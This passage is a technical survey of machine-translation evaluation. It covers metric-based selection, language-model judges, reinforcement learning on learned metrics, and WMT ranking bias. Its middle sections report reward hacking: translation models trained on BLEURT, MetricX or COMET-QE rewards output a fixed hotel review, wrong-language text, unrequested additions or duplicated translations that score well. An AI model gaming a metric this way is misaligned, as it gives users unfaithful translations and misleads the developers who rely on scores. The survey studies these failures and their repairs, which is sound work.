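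Software settings can also make the metric less reliable. Running COMET at lower numerical precision to save time on a CPU raised the average English–German score from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs it ranked in the same order as people did fell from 88.5% to 38.5%. A developer who looked only at the average might think the translations had improved.

### Why a second metric does not settle the question

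Researchers cannot fairly evaluate MBR output with the metric used to select it, so they often use a different one. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this solves the problem. They generated 128 candidate translations per sentence with the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro, used various metrics to select among them, and had people mark errors in the selected translations for 400 passages in each of six language pairs. The same rater judged all the versions of a passage.

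Across the full set of test languages, XCOMET and CometKiwi scored the translations chosen by MetricX-QE, a quality estimation metric, higher than the output of greedy decoding. Yet the human raters found significantly more serious or more numerous errors in the chosen translations than in the greedy output. Evaluating with XCOMET or CometKiwi did not remove the bias, probably because these metrics are trained on similar ratings to MetricX-QE and share some of its biases. However, BLEURT, chrF and an older version of COMET scored the chosen translations below the greedy output.

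The table shows average error points per passage, so lower is better. "Other" includes style, terminology and local conventions, such as date formats.

| Output | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Both MetricX versions | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
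| Varied group of metrics | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

When a single MetricX version chose the output, accuracy got worse and the "other" category improved. Fluency barely changed, so selection did not simply trade accuracy for fluency. Greedy output already had few fluency errors, so there was little room for improvement. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier systems benefited more from metric selection because their output was less polished.

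One Chinese sentence reported that a seller had not shipped an item yet and could send it in the afternoon. The greedy translation was slightly awkward but correct: "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." MetricX and XCOMET both chose a version in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet", which is natural for a seller to say but not in the source.

Kovacs and colleagues note that MetricX compares candidates only with one another, not with the source, so a fluent invention that appears in many candidates can win. This weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE does use the source and the translations it chose had even more accuracy errors.

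Their remedy is to choose the translation with an ensemble, or group, of metrics. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127, and the system outputs the candidate with the best average rank. Suppose three metrics rank a candidate with a wrong dose 0, 30 and 45, and a correct candidate 3, 2 and 4. Their average ranks are 25 and 3, so the correct candidate wins even though one metric ranked the wrong dose first. Averaging ranks instead of scores also prevents a metric with a wide range of scores from dominating the others.

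The varied group in the table, which combined neural and string-overlap metrics, had significantly fewer error points than greedy decoding and also improved accuracy. Combining the two versions of MetricX did not help, presumably because closely related metrics make the same mistakes. A varied ensemble can still fail if all its metrics miss the same error, and it needs more computation than a single metric. A version that needed less computation used quality estimation to reduce the 128 candidates to 32 before MBR decoding and did equally well, with a total of 1.27.

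These results come from one translation model and one rater per passage. The average also hides differences between metrics. On English–German, output chosen by COMET22 had 2.07 error points, compared with 2.22 for greedy decoding and 2.74 for output chosen by XCOMET. On Chinese–English, COMET22's choices were slightly worse than greedy output.

### When people preferred the metric's choice

Earlier human evaluations were more favourable to metric selection, although they compared it with beam search rather than greedy decoding. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) sampled 1,000 candidates per sentence and chose among them using MBR decoding with several metrics. Professional translators then marked the errors. For English–German, beam search averaged 2.03 error points, while MBR decoding with two versions of BLEURT averaged 1.57 and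 1.66, both significant improvements. German–English improved slightly, from 0.35 to 0.30 and 0.27.

The translations became more faithful too. In the English–German output chosen by the newer version of BLEURT, major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58, major omissions from 18 to 7, and words that were wrong for the context from 151 to 98. This is partly because beam search tends to choose common, literal wording. It translated a German phrase meaning that an outbreak had been predictable as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", and the model gave this a far higher probability than either of two correct human translations. BLEURT's choices also shared fewer words with the reference, and the BLEU score fell from 34.3 to 25.4, even though the translators thought the output was better.

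The benefit depended on good candidates. With a weaker translation model, people rated the beam search output 4.31 out of 6 and the translations chosen using BLEURT only 3.55. Poor samples hurt MBR decoding in two ways, because it chooses from them and also uses them as references.

Quality estimation (QE) reranking did worse than MBR decoding on the same candidates from the stronger model. People rated the translations selected with two QE versions of COMET 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT. Some of these QE selections were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding rejects such candidates because they differ from most of the others, while nothing stops QE reranking from selecting a bad candidate that the metric scores too highly.

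*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) found the same weakness in reranking with a single metric. It also tested tuned reranking, which uses a weighted sum of four quality estimation metrics and the translation model's own probability, with weights chosen to give a high COMET score on separate data. People rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Test | Beam search | One QE metric | Tuned reranking | MBR with COMET |
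|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.27 |
| English–Russian, large model | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.66 |
| English–German, small model | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90 | 3.79 |
| English–French, small model | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 | 4.05 |

The gains from tuned reranking and MBR decoding were significant only for the small models. In a more detailed English–Russian evaluation, however, error annotators found that tuned reranking reduced major errors from 239 to 141 and critical errors from 49 to 45, while using the single metric increased critical errors to 80. Tuned reranking is a kind of ensemble, so its success fits the later result from Kovacs and colleagues.

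These studies differ in their translation models, metrics and comparison outputs, so no single factor explains why their results conflict. Candidate quality probably matters. Selection helps when candidates differ in ways that the metric can judge correctly, as they did for Freitag's English–German system. A strong language model produces more good candidates, so the metric's mistakes have more influence on the choice.

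### Language models as judges

Developers can also have a general-purpose language model choose the translation. The University of Amsterdam did this for its entry in WMT's 2026 competition, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translated a text eight times, trying to improve on their previous version each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the candidates in pairs and was prompted to pick the more accurate and more natural translation.

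Language models sometimes favour whichever candidate comes first, so the judge compared each pair in both orders. A candidate gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat, so if the judge chose whichever came first both times, neither candidate's score changed. The system found a winner for each translation model in this way, then compared each winner with the other model's candidates to choose the final output. This took 142 comparisons per text, while a full tournament among all 16 candidates would have taken 240.

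Wu and colleagues tested the judges on human-rated translations from the 2025 competition. For each language, they used about 200 texts, with eight randomly chosen translations of each. The table shows each method's rank correlation with human ratings and how often it identified the best translation. A random choice would be right about 12.5% of the time.

| Method | Chinese: correlation | Chinese: found the best | Russian: correlation | Russian: found the best |
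|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.224 | 20.2% | 0.306 | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.208 | 19.7% | 0.308 | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.023 | 18.2% | 0.064 | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi22 | 0.016 | 15.2% | 0.022 | 11.0% |

The language-model judges ranked the candidates much better than the metrics did in both languages. Choosing the single best translation is harder, and it matters more for the output. The judges' advantage on this test was large for Russian but small for Chinese, where even Gemini 3.5 Flash missed the best translation four times out of five. Newer judges were also more consistent. Reversing the order of two Chinese translations changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdict in 13.5% of cases, compared with 51.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

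The candidates in this test came from many translation systems, while those for the competition entry were successive versions from two models and may be more alike. If a model's first version omits a clause and no revision restores it, judges cannot choose a complete translation from that model. Gemini 3.5 Flash also judged its own translations against GPT-5.4's, and comparing candidates in both orders does not remove any preference it may have for its own style. Wu and colleagues report no human ratings of the final entry, and they did not test whether their judges notice a wrong number or name in an otherwise good translation.

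## What goes wrong when a learned metric becomes the training reward?

Developers can also train the translation model itself to produce translations that a learned metric scores highly, much as Shen and colleagues did with BLEU. They then don't have to sample and score many candidates for every translation, as they do when they leave the model unchanged and choose among its outputs. But the model can also learn to write text that scores well and isn't a translation at all.

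### How the training works

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to scores for its own output. One round of training for translation has four steps:

1. The model samples several translations of a source text.
2. A metric gives each translation a score, which serves as the reward.
3. Training makes the translations with better rewards more probable and the others less probable.
4. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting probabilities.

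The updated model then samples the translations for the next round.

A common recent method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each translation with the others sampled for the same source. If r is a translation's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Four translations with rewards of 80, 70, 60 and 50 have advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the other two, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. A large weight β on the drift penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so it can neither improve much nor go far wrong.

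Training exploits a metric's weaknesses more thoroughly than selection from a fixed pool does. Suppose a model writes in the wrong language once in every 1,000 translations, and the metric always gives that output the highest score. If the metric chooses among eight samples, about 0.8% of the final translations will be in the wrong language, and that rate will stay the same however long the system is used. Now suppose developers repeatedly train the model on the chosen translations, each time until its samples are in the wrong language as often as those translations are. The share of its samples in the wrong language rises to 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Real training is more gradual, but a rare error can spread in the same way.

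Training also spreads errors from one sentence to others, because an update that makes a trick more likely for one source text changes the network that translates all of them. Selection handles each source text separately, so an error on one does not affect the others.

### A hotel review for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested metrics by using each one as the reward for training ordinary translation systems. They used the training method of Shen and colleagues, which has no drift penalty.

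An English–German system trained with BLEURT as the reward gave the same output for 689 of 3,003 test sentences, and for another 386 it gave a version that differed by one capital letter. The output was a German hotel review praising the location and the staff, whatever the English was about. BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference, scored this review 0.897 when the reference was the single letter "a", 0.869 when it was "123", and 0.834 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." During training, the average BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero.

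The review is also in poor German. It is repetitive and garbles the word for "helpful" as "hilfehilfsbereit". Optimizing a metric can therefore destroy both fluency and faithfulness instead of trading one for the other.

Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews in the system's original training data, which would have made such a sentence easy for it to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's own training data had a related bias, but did not test this. The problem appeared only when the systems translated out of English. Another metric, BARTScore, scores text by the probability a language model assigns to it. Using it as the training reward led a German–English system to write "Mallorca!" over and over.

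Training on COMET caused no such collapse. BLEU fell by 15% on English–German, but scores on other learned metrics rose. The researchers point out that these gains don't prove COMET is sound, because the metrics may share undiscovered flaws.

They tried two repairs on the English–German system. One mixed the BLEURT reward with ordinary training on human translations, in roughly equal parts. The other combined BLEURT with a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. With the combined metrics, the system stopped repeating itself and its output was as varied as the human references. COMET scores also improved, though the BLEURT–COMET system was trained partly to raise them.

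### Advice on drinking whisky

Unlike BLEURT, quality estimation doesn't need a reference translation for every training sentence, so developers can use it to train on any text in the source language. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with a simpler method than GRPO. They had their models generate eight translations of each text, then trained them only on the one with the highest reward.

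One Chinese source to be translated into English was a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. The table shows the rewards that a quality estimation version of COMET gave to three outputs.

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky: | 2.84 |
| The same heading, followed by five tips on responsible drinking | 5.60 |
| So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky: (German) | 4.58 |

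Such errors were rare at first and could stay rare for much of training before rising sharply. The worst case was NLLB-200, a multilingual model that translated among English, Ukrainian and Czech. Its average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, while its BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. The researchers inspected the output and found a great deal of text in the wrong language. The COMET scores did not reflect this, probably because COMET is closely related to the metric that supplied the reward.

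BLEURT scores revealed the collapse here, but using BLEURT as the reward caused a collapse in the hotel experiment. A metric can therefore be useful for checking one reward but useless for checking another.

He and colleagues repaired the reward by rejecting any candidate that was in the wrong language or was unusually long or short for its source. The same NLLB model then reached 79.3 on COMET and 65.9 on BLEURT. In one of their settings, training with the repaired reward improved BLEURT even though the reward fell. These rules can only detect errors that change the language or the length, so a translation of the medicine leaflet that says "may" instead of "must not" would pass both checks. He and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations remain a risk.

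### Korean for Chinese

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of these failures in *Mending the Holes*. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few existing translations, so they had to use quality estimation as the reward. They chose MetricX, whose scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

Several kinds of bad output scored well on the metrics. The examples below are outputs for an English sentence about making gymnastics safe for athletes, which the model should have translated into Chinese.

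| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| A Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| A paraphrase in English | 99.19 | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented ending | 81.06 | −2.05 |
| A Chinese translation, written twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |

The paper prints the second xCOMET score as −99.19, but the minus sign must be a misprint, because xCOMET scores run from 0 to 100. The invented ending, that athletes can concentrate on training without worrying about safety, fits the topic but isn't in the source. For a sentence about the founder of a doorbell company, an English paraphrase scored −0.66 on MetricX, although the target language was again Chinese. Liu and colleagues don't give scores for correct translations of these sentences, so the examples show that bad output can score well, but not that it scores better than good output.

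A model can exploit MetricX and xCOMET by writing its translation twice. Both metrics work with or without a reference and take all the texts joined together as input, so they can process the second copy as a reference that the first one matches. A language model with half a billion parameters learned to do this every time, but the larger models did not.

The researchers trained LLaMAX, a multilingual language model, on different rewards to measure how training amplified the other errors. The version of BLEU used here splits text into pieces the same way for every language. In the xCOMET column, output in the wrong language automatically gets the lowest score.

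| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| Full repaired reward | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |

Training on MetricX alone made an occasional mistake the model's normal behaviour, even with a drift penalty (β = 0.01). Researchers call this reward hacking, both in translation and in other AI systems.

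Checking the language fixed the most obvious problem but left BLEU below its starting value. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to padding, since the human references averaged 62 tokens and these translations averaged 79. But the original model's translations were even longer, so length can't fully explain the loss. This version scored higher on xCOMET than the fully repaired one, so a developer who looked only at that metric would have preferred it.

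### The repaired reward

The full reward adds a measure of whether the words of the source and the translation correspond:

- If the translation is in the wrong language, the reward is −25.
- Otherwise, the reward is the MetricX score + 20 × F1.

A wrong-language translation can never beat one in the right language, because −25 is the lowest possible MetricX score and F1 cannot be negative.

To compute F1, a multilingual network turns each token into a vector, and a program pairs source tokens with translation tokens that have similar meanings in context. If the source has m tokens, the translation has n, and the program finds a pairs, then precision is a/n and recall is a/m. Padding lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. F1 combines the two, and here it simplifies to

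F1 = 2a / (m + n).

In the medicine leaflet example, the F1 term penalizes invented words much more than a missing "not". Suppose that each word is one token and pairs with at most one word in the other sentence. The German sentence and its correct translation both have nine words, all paired, so F1 is 1 and adds 20 points. "The patient may take the tablets with alcohol" has eight words, all paired, so its F1 is 16/17 and adds 18.8 points. A correct translation padded with nine invented words has an F1 of 18/27, which adds only 13.3 points.

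The reward deducts 1.2 points for the missing "not" and 6.7 for the padding, although the missing word is far more dangerous. It would also deduct 1.2 points for a missing "the", which is harmless. Like BLEU, the alignment score weights every word equally, so any extra penalty for reversing the meaning has to come from MetricX. Word alignment may also miss a wrong dose, because "15" and "50" appear in the same place and have similar vectors.

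The alignment score created a new weakness. A word copied from the source matches itself perfectly, so a model could raise F1 by leaving source words untranslated. Liu and colleagues therefore used a program to find and mask foreign-language passages before calculating the score.

They chose the weight of 20 by testing six values. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, BLEU on separate test sentences rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while MetricX and xCOMET got slightly worse. At 25, all three got worse. BLEU is a flawed measure of meaning, but they based their choice on it because, unlike the reward, it has no learned component for the training to exploit.

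The training used 250 sentences for each of 1,016 language directions, with no human translations. LLaMAX's average score from the Gemini 3 Flash judge rose from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100 across 1,414 directions. The other two models had smaller BLEU gains, from 13.8 to 14.3 for Qwen3-8B and from 16.0 to 17.0 for TranslateGemma.

### Can a metric penalize copying and still encourage it?

Liu and colleagues also report that models trained on quality estimation sometimes repeated the source, and that a metric could give the repeated text a perfect score. However, most of their published examples are paraphrases and translations into other languages, which may score differently from exact copies.

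Even a metric that penalizes copying can encourage it during training, because GRPO compares a model's outputs with each other, not with human references. Suppose a metric gives human translations about 0.60 and copied source text only 0.20. If a model barely knows the target language, its four samples might be a copy of the source and three translations that score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The copy has the highest score in the group, so GRPO makes copying more likely. With the same metric, a stronger model whose translations score 0.50 would learn not to copy. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, copying is a particular risk for the languages they wanted to improve.

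### Adding BLEU to the reward

Adding BLEU to a learned reward should prevent the most extreme failures, at least where references exist. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference, and a Korean translation or a hotel review would share almost no words with a Chinese reference.

In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reason before translating. When they used only a learned, COMET-type metric as the reward, the reward rose but BLEU fell rapidly. They concluded that the model was writing vague paraphrases or copying source words. They then used the sum of BLEU and COMET, with separate terms to enforce the output format and discourage repetitive reasoning, and both scores rose.

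The fall in BLEU is weaker evidence of lost meaning than Ye and colleagues suggest. When Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT to choose translations, BLEU fell by almost nine points, but professional translators still preferred the result. The rise in both scores is also hard to interpret, because any successful training should raise the scores it optimizes. In their main results, Ye and colleagues measure quality as the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi. The first two make up the reward, and the third is closely related to COMET. Their smaller model averaged 66.3 on familiar kinds of text, compared with 65.5 for a model trained only on human translations, so even a slight bias toward the reward could account for the difference.

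Adding BLEU to the reward also brings back its bias toward wording close to the reference. The mixed reward may prevent nonsense but make good free translations less likely.

### Retraining the reward model

A reward model can also become less reliable as the translator changes. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this with Chinese video subtitles. They trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from weaker ones by Qwen2.5-7B, and it was right 99.5% of the time. They then used it to train the Qwen model, with the drift penalty switched off.

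The reward rose throughout training, but the translations, as judged by GPT-4o, improved at first and then got worse, and the translation model began to add content that wasn't in the source. This was probably because the reward model had only learned to recognize the weaknesses of the original Qwen translations. Once the translation model stopped making those mistakes, the reward model had little basis for judging the new ones.

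Li and colleagues therefore alternated between training the translator and training the reward model. After each round, they retrained the reward model to distinguish the translator's latest output from GPT-4o's. They also kept some older output in the training data so that the reward model would still detect earlier mistakes.

| Subtitle translations | GPT-4o's rating (out of 4) | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
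| Original Qwen model | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Trained directly on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| First reward model | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| Reward model retrained once | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| Reward model retrained twice | 3.53 | 66.5 |

The first retraining helped, but after the second, the two measures gave conflicting results. The ratings are also a problem because GPT-4o judged translations against references it had written itself, so its ratings partly measure how closely a translation resembles GPT-4o's own. The reward model was training for the same resemblance.

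In experiments on WMT texts, the researchers had the reward model also predict BLEU scores, so that it could use what BLEU measures without needing a reference during the translator's training. For English–Chinese, BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds without this addition and rose from 34.8 to 39.4 with it. CometKiwi rose in both cases, to 71.9 and 72.6, so CometKiwi scores alone would have shown little of the difference between the two sets of translations.

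### Which repairs people checked

Other metrics may not reliably show whether these repairs work. At WMT25, for example, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in almost all the automatic rankings but did considerably worse in the human evaluation, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The table shows who or what evaluated the translations in each study.

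| Study | Repair | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Combined metrics; ordinary training mixed in | Other metrics |
| He and colleagues | Language and length rules | Metrics and professional translators |
| Liu and colleagues | Language check and word alignment | Metrics, a language model and native speakers |
| Ye and colleagues | BLEU added to COMET | Metrics, including those in the reward |
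| Li and colleagues | Retrained reward model; predicted BLEU | Metrics and GPT-4o |

Li and colleagues did ask three people to rate subtitle translations, but only to check GPT-4o's ratings, which agreed well with theirs.

When translating from English into Chinese, the model produced by the repaired training did at least as well as the starting model in 92.5% of cases, according to the professional translators. From Chinese into English, the figure was 87.3%. The native speakers who worked with Liu and colleagues compared the newly trained LLaMAX with the original. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the new model in 42% of cases and the original in about 24%. For English–Kannada, they preferred the new model in 51% and the original in about 10%. The rest were ties.

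These results are good evidence that training on a repaired reward can improve translations. They don't isolate the effect of the repair, because people in both studies compared the system trained on the repaired reward with the system before training, not with one trained on the unrepaired reward. People can spot a mix-up between Korean and Chinese without a translator, but they would have to count wrong numbers, lost negations and small omissions to establish whether a repaired reward still encourages them.

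*Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (Ouyang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a check. It compared six rewards, including MetricX, COMET and several language models used as judges, for a system that translates while the speaker is still talking. Human evaluators assessed English–Chinese systems trained on four of the six rewards, and the one trained on MetricX did best. MetricX was also the only reward that did consistently well on the automatic metrics.

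Even so, MetricX was easy to fool. An early version of the system translated "There is a technique element too" into Chinese as "Yes, I understand. Thank you", and MetricX gave this −0.53, close to a perfect score. Part of the problem was a program that divided the output into pieces and forced each piece to match a reference sentence. The researchers replaced it with one that can leave sentences unmatched, and gave unmatched sentences the worst possible score. The reward also counted speed, but only when a sentence's MetricX score was at least −5, since a system can always be fast by translating badly.

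After these repairs, Ouyang and colleagues manually compared 100 of the final system's translations with those from before reinforcement learning. In 28% of cases the new translation read more smoothly, because the system had waited for more of the sentence before translating. In another 10% it was more faithful. For example, it correctly translated "counterfactual", which the old system had turned into "contract template". But in 6% it left something out. When one speaker said that parts of a predicted program might contain errors "as they are grayed out", the new translation dropped the explanation. The researchers suspect that MetricX rewards smooth text enough to outweigh the penalty for small omissions. BLEU did not improve along with the learned metrics, and an evaluation by Gemini 3.1 Pro added to their concern that the system was still exploiting its reward.

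## How can one tell that a system's score has been inflated by its metric?

The most direct test is to have people rank the same systems that a metric has ranked. If a system places several spots lower in the human ranking, the metric probably overrated it. WMT's yearly competition provides both rankings, and in 2024 and 2025 the leader of the automatic ranking did worse with human judges.

### Automatic winners and human judges

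*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Unbabel-Tower70B came first for every language pair in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. Unbabel had used COMET to choose the system's output by MBR decoding. The automatic ranking combined two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, according to *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025). But both are trained on similar data to COMET, so a system tuned to COMET could gain an advantage on them too.

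Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking for all but one language pair in 2025, and it was a good system despite its lower human ratings. Kocmi and colleagues report that human judges put it among the winners for 10 language pairs in the category for "constrained" systems, whose developers accept limits on how they build them. The metrics erred in ranking it above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won in 14 pairs when people judged.

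The organisers treat this result as evidence that automatic scores are biased. Before the human evaluation, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned that its ranking might favour systems that use quality estimation or MBR decoding to choose their output. Training on a metric, as in the experiments with MetricX and BLEURT rewards, could give a system the same advantage.

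A system can also drop in the human ranking without having been tuned to a metric, if it makes an error that the metrics miss. One of the 2025 tasks was to translate English into Egyptian Arabic. A system that wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety common in news and books, would fail that task, and Egyptian readers would notice. A metric that compares meanings across languages might hardly lower the score. An error like this should cause a very large drop for one language and little change elsewhere, while tuning to a metric should inflate the scores for many languages. Results for each language pair are therefore more informative than an overall rank, though both causes can affect the same system.

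For its 2026 competition, WMT announced that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking. It also planned to stop using automatic scores to exclude systems from the human evaluation, unless they were obviously broken. An inflated score could then no longer keep another system out of that evaluation.

### When one metric both tunes and tests

Pombal and colleagues call the general problem metric interference: developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. They write the resulting score as

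score = M(x, h(x; M′), r).

Here x is the source, r is the reference, and M is the metric used for evaluation. The translation h depends on the source and on M′, the metric used in development. Interference is direct if M′ is used to choose among finished translations, as in MBR decoding, and indirect if it is used to change the model itself, for example to select its training data or compute its reward.

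To study indirect interference, the researchers trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or because a particular metric scored them highest. On each metric, the model trained on that metric's selection scored best. For English–Chinese, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored 73.0 on CometKiwi and the one trained on MetricX's scored 72.1, but on MetricX the order was reversed. Both models scored better than the one trained on random data on nearly all the metrics. Even chrF rose from 24.4 to 26.6 with CometKiwi's selection. The improvement over random data was therefore probably real, but the scores could not show which metric had selected the better data.

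Direct interference produced more disagreement. The researchers sampled 20 translations of each sentence from the translation model Tower-V2-7B and used different metrics to choose among them by MBR decoding. The table gives the English–Chinese scores. MetricX counts errors here, so lower is better.

| Method | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
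| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Using COMET to choose the output raised the COMET score by more than a point. According to an earlier estimate, when one system leads by that much, people would prefer it more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues think this is too optimistic when COMET has also chosen the output. CometKiwi and MetricX scores also improved, but chrF fell by 3.5 points and BLEURT by 0.3.

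As Freitag's experiment with BLEURT showed, a fall in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse. To interpret the disagreement between COMET and chrF, we need to know how the two scores move together when a system improves for some other reason.

Pombal and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with a 70-billion-parameter version, using greedy decoding for both. For more than 70% of sentences, COMET and chrF agreed on whether the larger model's translation was better or worse. They then compared the smaller model's greedy output with its output selected using COMET, and the metrics agreed on about 63% of sentences. On roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell, so a minority of sentences caused the disagreement between the average scores. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average.

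That extra rise could still reflect improvements that chrF cannot detect, such as better paraphrasing. The researchers checked this with human ratings from WMT's 2024 English–Chinese competition. They compared GPT-4 and the COMET-tuned Tower system with four systems that had not used COMET. For the same difference in human ratings, Tower had a larger COMET advantage over those systems than GPT-4 did. This is better evidence of inflation than a disagreement between two metrics, although GPT-4 is a different model and its style may account for part of the gap.

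A second metric is not enough to rule out inflation. Selecting translations with BLEURT also made COMET scores too high relative to chrF, though by less than selecting with COMET did. The two metrics' scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75, part of which may come from a shared bias. Kovacs and colleagues found the same problem using human raters, who marked more errors in output that two other learned metrics had scored as an improvement.

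Language models trained as judges also give inflated scores to translations chosen using those scores. For Chinese–English, choosing translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised its average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

### Estimating the score without interference

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST. It estimates what score a translation would normally get from the metric that chose it, given its scores on other metrics:

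1. Collect translations that no metric helped to choose, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict each COMET score from the other scores.
3. Score the tuned system's translations with the other metrics, and use the regression model's predictions in place of their COMET scores.

Suppose that ordinary translations with a chrF score of 40 and a CometKiwi score of 81 usually score about 86 on COMET. If a translation selected using COMET has the same chrF and CometKiwi scores but scores 89 on COMET, MINTADJUST replaces the 89 with the predicted 86. The method needs no human ratings, but it also removes the extra points when they reflect a real improvement that the other metrics didn't detect. The prediction may still be too high, because scores from related metrics such as CometKiwi are somewhat inflated as well.

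The researchers tested the method on Unbabel's 2024 system in 11 language pairs. The table gives the soft pairwise accuracy for comparisons between that system and its rivals. The strongest rivals are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Score | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
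| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction beat every individual metric, but its advantage over uncorrected COMET was only 0.0001 against all rivals and 0.007 against the strongest. It beat all the alternatives in five language pairs, but for English–Ukrainian it reduced COMET's accuracy from 0.814 to 0.715. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems in the competition reached 0.866 against all rivals. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers found this version by trying many combinations on the same test data.

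The results for single languages explain why the uncorrected metrics did so well. For English–Czech, COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all had an accuracy of 0.998. All the automatic rankings put Unbabel's system first, so an accuracy that close to 1 means that human judges also put it ahead of nearly every rival. It deserved first place there, even if its score was too high. For English–Japanese, COMET, xCOMET and MetricX all had an accuracy of 0.548, barely above chance, so switching from one to another would not have corrected the ranking.

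A metric unrelated to COMET can avoid COMET's bias and still be wrong for other reasons. Switching to chrF would have helped for Japanese, where chrF's accuracy was 0.766, but it was the worst choice overall. Its accuracy for English–Czech was only 0.307, probably because it underrated good translations whose wording differed from the reference.

### The 2026 comparison of metrics

If many developers tune their systems to learned metrics, those metrics should get worse at ranking the systems in a competition. The results of WMT's 2026 metrics competition are consistent with this. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the official scores for eight translation directions and adds TransRubric, Tencent's method of prompting a language model to find errors and grade their severity. In the table, the passage score measures how closely the difference between a metric's scores for two translations of the same passage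 matches the difference between their human ratings. The system score is soft pairwise accuracy.

| Metric | Passages | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
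| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi22 | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

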